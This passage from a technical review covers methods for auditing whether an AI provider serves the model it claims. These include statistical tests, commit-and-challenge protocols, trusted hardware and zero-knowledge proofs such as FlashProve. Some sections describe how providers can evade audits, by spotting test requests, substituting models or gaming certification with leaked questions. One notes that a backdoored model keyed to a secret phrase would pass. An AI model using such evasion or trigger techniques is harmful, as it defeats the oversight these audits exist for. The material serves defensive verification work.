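Karvonen and colleagues emphasise the detection score of 0.999 for four-bit weights at 300 tokens. On their stricter measure, which allows at most 1% false alarms, the score is 0.977, and near-perfect detection takes about 1,000 tokens, which is still only a few long answers.

The threshold depends on which setups count as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the unmodified Qwen3-30B in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, the average gap was 0.06. The four-bit copy in vLLM had an average gap of 0.05, not counting tokens that the checker's sampling filters ruled out. The researchers excluded the Hugging Face runs from their main results for this model because including them would have hidden real changes. An auditor should therefore agree on the permitted software with the provider before setting a threshold.

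At temperature 0 there is no noise, so anyone with the weights can run the test without a seed. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of an eight-bit copy, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the weights are wrong.

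### Checking the arithmetic without a full rerun

LambdaClass' *CommitLLM*, which the software company developed with the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems at the University of Buenos Aires, avoids rerunning the whole model. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying a matrix of weights W by a list of activations x to get a result y. Before the service starts, the checker picks a secret random list r and computes v = rW once. Later, the checker only has to test whether

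v · x = r · y.

To check a provider's claim that y = Wx, a verifier can choose a secret random vector r, compute rW in advance, and test whether ry equals (rW)x. If y is correct, both sides equal rWx. A provider that doesn't know r has almost no chance of finding a wrong y that passes. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the full product takes about 16.8 million multiplications, while the test takes 8,192 once rW has been computed.

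With each response, the provider returns a short receipt that commits it to the calculation, the settings and the prompt. The checker can then challenge particular tokens and layers, and the provider has to reveal the values behind them. Wrong weights in the revealed part fail an exact test, so the checker needs no statistical threshold there. Attention is the exception, because the checker can reproduce it only approximately. In tests on two models with long prompts, the largest mismatch was 9 steps on an eight-bit scale, and more than 99.8% of values were within one step.

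Recording the calculation adds 12% to 14% to the work of generating a response, and preparing the commitment takes further computation. The provider also has to keep the underlying data until the challenge period ends. For Llama 70B, a routine check of ten layers takes about 1.3 milliseconds per token on an ordinary processor. LambdaClass has tested only models with eight-bit weights and activations, and describes the project as still in development.

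The checker needs the weights only to prepare v and a Merkle root. An auditor with a day's access to a secret model could therefore prepare both and check responses for months afterwards. But each challenge reveals an x and the matching Wx, and 4,096 independent pairs are enough to solve for a matrix with 4,096 columns. A provider with secret weights would have to limit the number of challenges severely, which is presumably why LambdaClass proposes the protocol for open models.

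### Recomputing with secret weights

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, have the provider do the recomputation and prove the result:

1. The provider publishes the hash of a full-precision reference model.
2. While answering, it logs the model's scores for each token, which takes about a kilobyte per token even for the largest open models. It sends the user a hash of the log with the response.
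3. An auditor posing as an ordinary user sends a request. Only after receiving the response and the hash does the auditor ask for a proof.
4. The provider reruns the request with the reference model and proves how far the logged scores are from the recomputed ones.

The auditor never sees the weights, but can compare the published hash with the audited checkpoint. If the audited weights are in BF16, the auditor can convert them to 32 bits without loss and compute the expected hash in advance.

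Guo and colleagues' prototype produces the proof in a TEE, so the auditor still has to trust the hardware. Unlike the attested services in the previous section, the prototype needs a TEE only for the few audited requests. A proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference, but the logging reduces the service's throughput by at most 1%. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the TEE but would require much more computation.

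The auditor compares the scores by converting them to probabilities and measuring how much probability would have to move between tokens to make the two sets equal. For Llama 3 70B, this distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens when the model ran in BF16 as claimed, at 1.7% when an FP8 copy replaced it, and at 11% when the 8B model replaced it. The auditor flags a response if the distance exceeds the limit at too many tokens.

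With thresholds calibrated in advance, a single check caught 42% to 99% of responses from a smaller model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those from an FP8 copy. Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest responses would fail. This estimate is uncertain because they extrapolated it from the most extreme of only a few thousand honest responses.

Guo and colleagues also assume that a dishonest provider wants to save money. They exclude providers willing to use more computing power to serve a different model. This assumption is reasonable for billing disputes but less so for safety audits, since a provider might replace a cautious model with an equally expensive one that refuses fewer requests.

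### How many responses to check

Suppose that a fraction f of responses comes from another model and that each check catches a substitution with probability d. Then n random checks catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ.

The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of detection, which does not depend on how many responses the service produces. Guo and colleagues reported the 42% for a smaller Llama model and the 1.3% for an FP8 copy of Qwen3-32B, both on school mathematics.

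| Responses from another model (f) | Substitutions caught per check (d) | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 42% | 712 |
| 10% | 1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 1.3% | about 23,000 |

False alarms add up in the same way. If each check wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, an honest provider has a 95% chance of being flagged at least once in 300 checks. The auditor therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate per check or has to tolerate a few failures.

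Guo and colleagues suggest running 3,000 checks a day and rejecting the provider if four or more fail. By their estimate, an honest provider has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of being rejected on a given day. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and only 1% of those are caught, its daily chance of rejection is about 35%, and its chance of going 30 days without being rejected is about 2 in a million.

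The formula works only if the checks are independent. During Anthropic's routing bug, follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so 300 messages from one account could all have missed the affected servers. An auditor should spread the checks over many accounts, regions and times of day.

### Tests that need only an API

A customer who can't get receipts or seeds from the provider can still compare answers statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to test whether answers from the API and answers from reference weights could have come from the same distribution, given the same prompts and settings.

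Their best test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. It then combines three averages:

distance = similarity within the reference set + similarity within the API set − 2 × similarity between the sets

Suppose two reference answers agree at 30 of 50 positions on average, two API answers agree at 34, and a reference answer and an API answer agree at 28. The distance is 30 + 34 − 2 × 28 = 8. If both sets of answers came from the same distribution, the distance would be close to 0. To see how large a distance can arise by chance, the tester repeatedly draws both sets from the reference model and recomputes the distance.

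Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantised and watermarked models. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

With plain text, which is all that many APIs return, the test always distinguished models from different families, but it distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from the 70B version only 75% of the time. This is a serious weakness because a smaller model from the same family is an obvious substitute for a provider that wants to save money.

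This test flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints in 2024, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together's endpoints passed every test even though the company disclosed that it used quantisation, so a pass is weak evidence that the weights are unmodified.

The test also weakens quickly if the provider substitutes only some responses. The distance is the square of a difference between averages, so replacing a fraction f of the responses produces f² times the distance that replacing all of them would. At 10%, that is a hundredth of the full distance, which is easy to lose in the noise. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that mixing models this way reduces the test's power, and that classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing do little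 better than chance on quantised copies. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate the substituted share directly, using reference fingerprints of 16 models from 10 families.

### Closed models and drift

Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model to generate reference answers, but when checking a reseller, they can get those answers from the official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested three unofficial resellers this way. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed statistically from OpenAI's. According to the paper, passing the test would not certify a reseller as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

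If the suspect is the official provider, the tester can only compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues also propose their test for this purpose. It can detect drift, a change in behaviour over time, but a new system prompt could produce the same signal as new weights. It also cannot detect a substitution made before the first sample.

An auditor who tested the hashed checkpoint on secure hardware could save a few hundred of its answers, so that later API tests have a reference that comes from the audited file. The auditor would have to generate these answers with the same system prompt, template and settings as the public service, and replace them whenever the provider legitimately changes any of these.

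### When the provider recognises the test

A dishonest provider can try to recognise test requests and send only those to the audited model. Published benchmark questions are easy to spot, and so is an account that sends each of 25 prompts ten times. Karvonen and colleagues point out that their temperature-0 test has the same weakness, since a provider could serve the audited model at temperature 0 and a worse one at other temperatures.

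The provider can't do this if it must commit to its calculation before it learns which responses the auditor will check. Guo and colleagues' auditor asks for a proof only after the response has arrived. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) applies the same rule to features that a separate tool extracts from the model's activations. The provider commits to them in a Merkle tree before the checker sends its query, so it can't compute them with the genuine model afterwards. The commitment adds 224 bytes per request and at most 2.1% overhead when the server handles 32 requests together.

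Over time, a provider might learn to recognise the accounts or habits of an auditor posing as a user. The auditor can avoid this by sampling real traffic, as with signed responses from attested machines. If every response comes with a receipt or a known seed, the auditor can check past responses from randomly chosen users. The users should supply the sample, because a provider that chose it could leave out the substituted responses.

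Recomputation needs the complete input, including the earlier conversation and any system prompt the provider added. Users would therefore have to agree to share their conversations with the auditor, or the recomputation would have to run in a TEE.

Random sampling offers little protection against a provider that targets a few people. If one response in a million comes from another model, 300 perfect checks have only a 0.03% chance of finding one. A customer with reason to fear being targeted would need to have their own responses checked.

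## Cryptographic proofs that a committed model produced a response

Recomputation works only if the auditor has the weights or trusts a chip that has them. A zero-knowledge proof requires neither. The provider runs the model, then produces a proof, which is a file showing that the response follows from the committed weights and the prompt. Anyone can check the file on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights. Making a proof for a large model used to take many hours. It still takes a lot of computation, but in November 2026 Anthropic released a system that does it for a model with 400 billion weights on a single GPU.

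### How the scheme works

The details differ between systems, but the steps are roughly these:

1. The provider converts the model so that it uses only whole numbers, because most proof systems need exact arithmetic.
2. It publishes a commitment to the converted weights.
3. A user sends a prompt, and the provider runs the model and returns a response.
4. The provider computes the proof from the weights, the prompt, the response and the intermediate results. It can do this after the user already has the response.
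5. The user's program checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the response. If the provider used other weights, or someone changed the response on the way, the check fails.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, set out the properties that such a proof needs:

- Completeness: an honest provider that follows the procedure always gets a proof that passes.
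- Soundness: a provider whose claim is false can't make a proof that passes, except with a tiny probability.
- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

Their version of soundness also requires that the provider actually has suitable weights. Showing that such weights exist would not be enough, because in principle countless files share any given hash.

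### Why checking is easier than proving

The provider starts from a complete record of the calculation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai, reports that this record has about 600 billion numbers for 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights. Each number must fit a simple rule, such as being the sum or product of certain others. For functions like the exponential, the provider shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

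A checker who samples a few numbers at random would probably miss a single wrong one. Proof systems avoid this by turning the record into a polynomial, so any error changes almost all of the polynomial's values. For example, x² and 3x − 2 are equal only at x = 1 and x = 2, so a checker who picks x at random from a huge range will almost certainly see that they differ.

Sable and many other systems use a procedure called sumcheck. It combines a very large number of rules into one sum, then reduces the claim about the sum, one variable at a time, to a claim about a single random point. If there are n variables, each with degree at most d, and F is the set of possible random values, a false claim survives with probability at most

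n · d / |F|.

A record of 2⁴⁰ numbers needs 40 variables. With d = 3 and about 2¹²⁴ possible random values, the bound is 120/2¹²⁴, or about 2⁻¹¹⁷. Other parts of Sable's proof have larger errors, and Solberg puts the total at 2⁻¹⁰³.

The provider must commit to its record before it learns the random values, or it could prepare a false record that passes the check. Normally nobody is online to supply the values, so the provider derives them by hashing everything it has committed to so far.

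### One commitment for the audit and the service

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied such proofs to evaluation scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the checker can verify without exchanging messages with the prover. They describe their work as the first end-to-end demonstration for arbitrary machine-learning models.

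Let f be the model, W its weights and H(W) their hash. For each test question xᵢ, the provider publishes

(xᵢ, f(xᵢ), πᵢ, H(W)),

where πᵢ is a proof that weights with this hash gave this answer. Later, a user who sends a new input x\* can receive f(x\*) with a proof of the same form. If both proofs contain the same H(W), the weights that earned the score also produced the user's answer. *Attestable Audits* makes the same link with trusted hardware.

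If the provider publishes every test answer, a competitor could use the answers to train a copy of the model. The provider can instead make a further proof that reveals only the final score, but outsiders then can't look for problems that the average hides. South and colleagues mention face recognition, where a good overall score can conceal much worse results for some groups.

The models in their demonstration were small. For a classifier of handwritten digits, all the test proofs together took up less than 100 megabytes. They also ran a small language model based on GPT-2, which needed a separate proof for every token. The provider can make these proofs in parallel because it can generate the whole reply first. South and colleagues call this approach "predict, then prove". The user gets the answer without delay, and the proof follows later or only on request.

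### The fall in cost

Solberg reviews the earlier systems. zkLLM (2024) could prove an inference by a model with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. zkGPT (2025) proved an inference by GPT-2, a much smaller model, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. DeepProve, designed for people who rent machines they don't trust, covers every token of a reply.

| System | Model | Proving time |
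|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Up to 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes per inference |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds |
| Earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion weights | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Under 4 minutes for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

The times are not directly comparable, because the systems ran on different hardware and proved different things. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per weight and token, but Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge.

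The two rows for Llama 4 Maverick are the clearest comparison. The 14.3-hour figure comes from Anthropic's announcement, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. That is about one token every 51 seconds. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second, more than 5,000 times as fast, although part of the gain comes from proving many requests together. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen, whose research group also works on these proofs, on how the gap has been closing over the past two years. The workshop report describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

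### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on 2 November. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from several other institutions, including MIT and the Swiss university EPFL, and released the code for anyone to use. The table combines figures from Constantin, Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) and Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

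| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Time to commit to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per model |
| Requests that one commitment covers | About 16 million |
| Hardware for proving | One 80 GB H100, 24 processor cores, about 290 GB of ordinary memory |
| Speed with 24 requests together | 111 tokens per second |
| Speed with a single request | 17 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB per 1,024-token request |
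| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary serving | About 72 times across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

A user whose request is proved alone would wait about a minute for the proof. In a batch of 24, the wait is nearly four minutes, but the proving time per request is much lower. Razzaq explains that the work depends on the roughly 17 billion weights Maverick uses for each token, not all 400 billion. The prover also handles each stored request in a single pass and loads the weights from ordinary memory a few layers at a time, so one GPU is enough.

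The overhead figures are relative to vLLM running an eight-bit copy of Maverick on eight H100s. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes this baseline as prefill, the stage in which a model reads existing text. Generating text is slower, so the overhead relative to generating the same number of tokens may well be lower than 72 times.

Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it.

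### What one FlashProve proof covers

According to Solberg, a default FlashProve proof covers a window of at most 1,024 tokens and checks only one token, the one that the committed model ranks highest after that window. That is much less than news reports describe, which is a proof that a whole reply came from a committed model. FlashProve is a rival to Sable, so Solberg has a reason to stress its limits, but the description is specific enough to check against the published code.

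This default leaves the same loophole as TOPLOC, since a provider could write a 500-token reply with a cheaper model and prove only the token that the committed model would generate after it. Proving all 500 tokens separately would take one H100 about 77 minutes if each proof took as long as one for a full 1,024-token window.

FlashProve also has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply. Each token must meet a criterion looser than being the model's first choice, so a provider could presumably get some text from a similar model accepted. How much depends on how strict the criterion is.

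Other limits matter for an audit too:

- **Sampling.** FlashProve does not check the random choices a model makes at temperatures above 0, which is how most chat services run.
- **Length.** If the provider cuts a reply short, the proof treats it as a complete shorter reply. A safety warning at the end could disappear this way.
- **Context.** The window has to hold the conversation as well as the reply. Many system prompts alone are longer than 1,024 tokens.

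Sable avoids these three problems. One proof covers every token of the reply and the stopping rule, and Solberg's tests included replies of up to 16,384 tokens. For sampling, the user supplies a random value that determines the seed, so the provider can't choose a convenient one. The user also has to receive the whole text the model read, including any system prompt, because the check rejects a proof if the beginning of that text is hidden.

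Each Sable proof reveals a small part of the encoded weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them all. A provider that needs to keep its weights secret therefore can't use Sable as it stands. The proofs are also larger, at 106 to 477 MiB for the three models tested.

### The link to the audited checkpoint

Anthropic committed to a four-bit version of Maverick published by a third party, not to the weights that Meta released. FlashProve also replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers and tables. A valid proof therefore applies to this integer model. If an auditor had tested Meta's original checkpoint, someone would need to document or repeat the conversion to link the two models, and run new tests to show that the audit's findings still hold.

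The changes are large enough to affect the text. On two samples of Wikipedia text, FlashProve's top-ranked token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7%. Solberg notes that no task benchmark has been run on FlashProve's integer model. But Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so much of the difference may be harmless rewording. Solberg did not report safety tests, and the results for other quantised models show that safety can fall even when capability does not.

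A provider also can't serve the ordinary model and prove the integer one afterwards. If 6.8% of tokens differ, and the differences are independent, the chance that a 100-token reply matches exactly is 0.932¹⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. Nearly every honest reply would fail an exact check. The provider would have to use the integer model for all its users, or the checker would have to accept a looser match. Song's main objection to FlashProve and similar systems is that they prove a substitute for what the service actually runs.

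The auditor also has to confirm that the commitment was made from the audited weights. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from public weights. FlashProve uses a hiding commitment, which normally mixes in secret random values, so an auditor who holds the weights would presumably need those values from the provider. Solberg adds that the tables, scales and other constants need their own published hash. A provider that could choose them freely could change the model's behaviour without changing any weights.

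### A verifier with machine-checked proofs

Claude helped build FlashProve, and Anthropic acknowledges that its design choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore used Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof, to state the three properties and prove that the protocol satisfies them.

Two programs check FlashProve proofs. One is written in C++ and meant for everyday use. The other is written in Lean and is much slower, but the team has proved that it accepts only claims that the soundness theorem covers. The two programs agreed on every test proof. An auditor could use the C++ program routinely and the Lean program in a dispute.

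Pogorelec reports that the research paper, the Lean version and the running code might still not describe exactly the same protocol, and that a person has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they mean what they should. The program that makes the proofs has not been formally verified. That matters more to the provider than to an auditor, because a faulty prover could leak information about the weights but can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim.

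### Passing a proved audit with a bad model

An audit can be unsound even with a perfect proof that the deployed model is the audited one. Luck and colleagues show that a provider can pass a test whose result is cryptographically proved, using a model that performs badly afterwards. In one attack, the model scored over 99% on the audit data but less than 30% on new examples of the same kind.

In this attack, the provider sees some or all of the test questions in advance and prepares training data that makes the model do well on them. It then trains the model honestly on that data and commits to the result, so it doesn't need to change the weights after the audit or exploit a flaw in the cryptography. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reveal the manipulation.

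Here an auditor cannot assume that a score on a fixed set of questions predicts how the model will do on others, or that the provider settled on its model before seeing the questions. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six are vulnerable only if the auditor uses public test data, which their papers suggest doing. South and colleagues' digit test uses a public dataset, so it would have the same weakness.

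To fix this, the provider would commit to the model first and the auditor would then draw new questions, so that the test data is independent of both the model and its training data. The trick then becomes very hard, because a model that is right 30% of the time has about a 6 in a million chance of answering all ten fresh questions correctly. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes under their template has the certified property on the whole distribution of inputs, up to a small error.

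This advice is hard to follow for language models because a good set of dangerous-capability questions takes experts a long time to write, and once the provider has seen the questions, the auditor can't safely reuse them for the next version. The guarantee also covers only typical inputs. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains one secret phrase would pass, because fresh questions are very unlikely to contain that phrase.

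### Proving every response or a sample

If proving a response takes 72 times as much GPU time as serving it, a provider that proved every response would need about 72 extra GPUs for each one used for serving. Proving one response in a hundred would add 72% to the GPU bill, while proving one in a thousand would add about 7%.

An auditor needs far fewer proofs than that. Checking 300 random responses would usually catch a provider that substitutes 1% of its responses, and FlashProve would take about 48 minutes to generate those proofs on one H100. This assumes that every substituted response fails its check, but the default proof checks only one token, and a substitute model will often produce the same one. If it does so 80% of the time, the auditor needs about 1,500 proofs, which would take about four hours. A large provider could easily spare that much GPU time.

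The auditor has to count a missing proof as a failure, with some allowance for cases where an honest provider couldn't produce one. Sable, for instance, can't prove a response if an intermediate value goes outside the permitted range. Anyone can confirm that this happened if the weights are public, but if they are secret, the auditor would have to rely on the provider's explanation.

Song proposes to sample within each response as well. In FlashProve-Next, the provider serves the model in its normal floating-point form, commits to the intermediate results and proves only randomly selected pieces of the calculation. The number of pieces depends on how large a share of the computation may be wrong before the check has to catch it:

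| Share that may be wrong | Pieces to prove | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

These numbers are high because the provider derives the random selection by hashing its own commitment, and could retry until it gets a favourable selection. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. At the 50% setting, the 315 pieces consist of three groups of 105. If half of a group's work is wrong, the chance of missing it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵ per attempt, or at most 2⁻⁴¹ over all the attempts. An auditor could easily supply the randomness after the provider has committed, and 153 pieces would then be enough for an error rate below about one in a million.

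The default of 50% suits billing disputes better than safety audits. A provider that sends a request to a cheaper model gets nearly all of the computation wrong, so the check would catch it. But Song acknowledges that a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. A few tokens at the start of a response can turn a refusal of a harmful request into an answer. FlashProve-Next is also at an early stage. Its proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds, and Song lists part of the zero-knowledge argument for that version as open.

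For high-risk uses, South and colleagues suggest checking a proof for every response before anyone acts on it. At FlashProve's speed, that would mean waiting at least a minute for a full window and then about 20 seconds for the check. A hospital might accept that delay for a written report, but few people would accept it in a chat.
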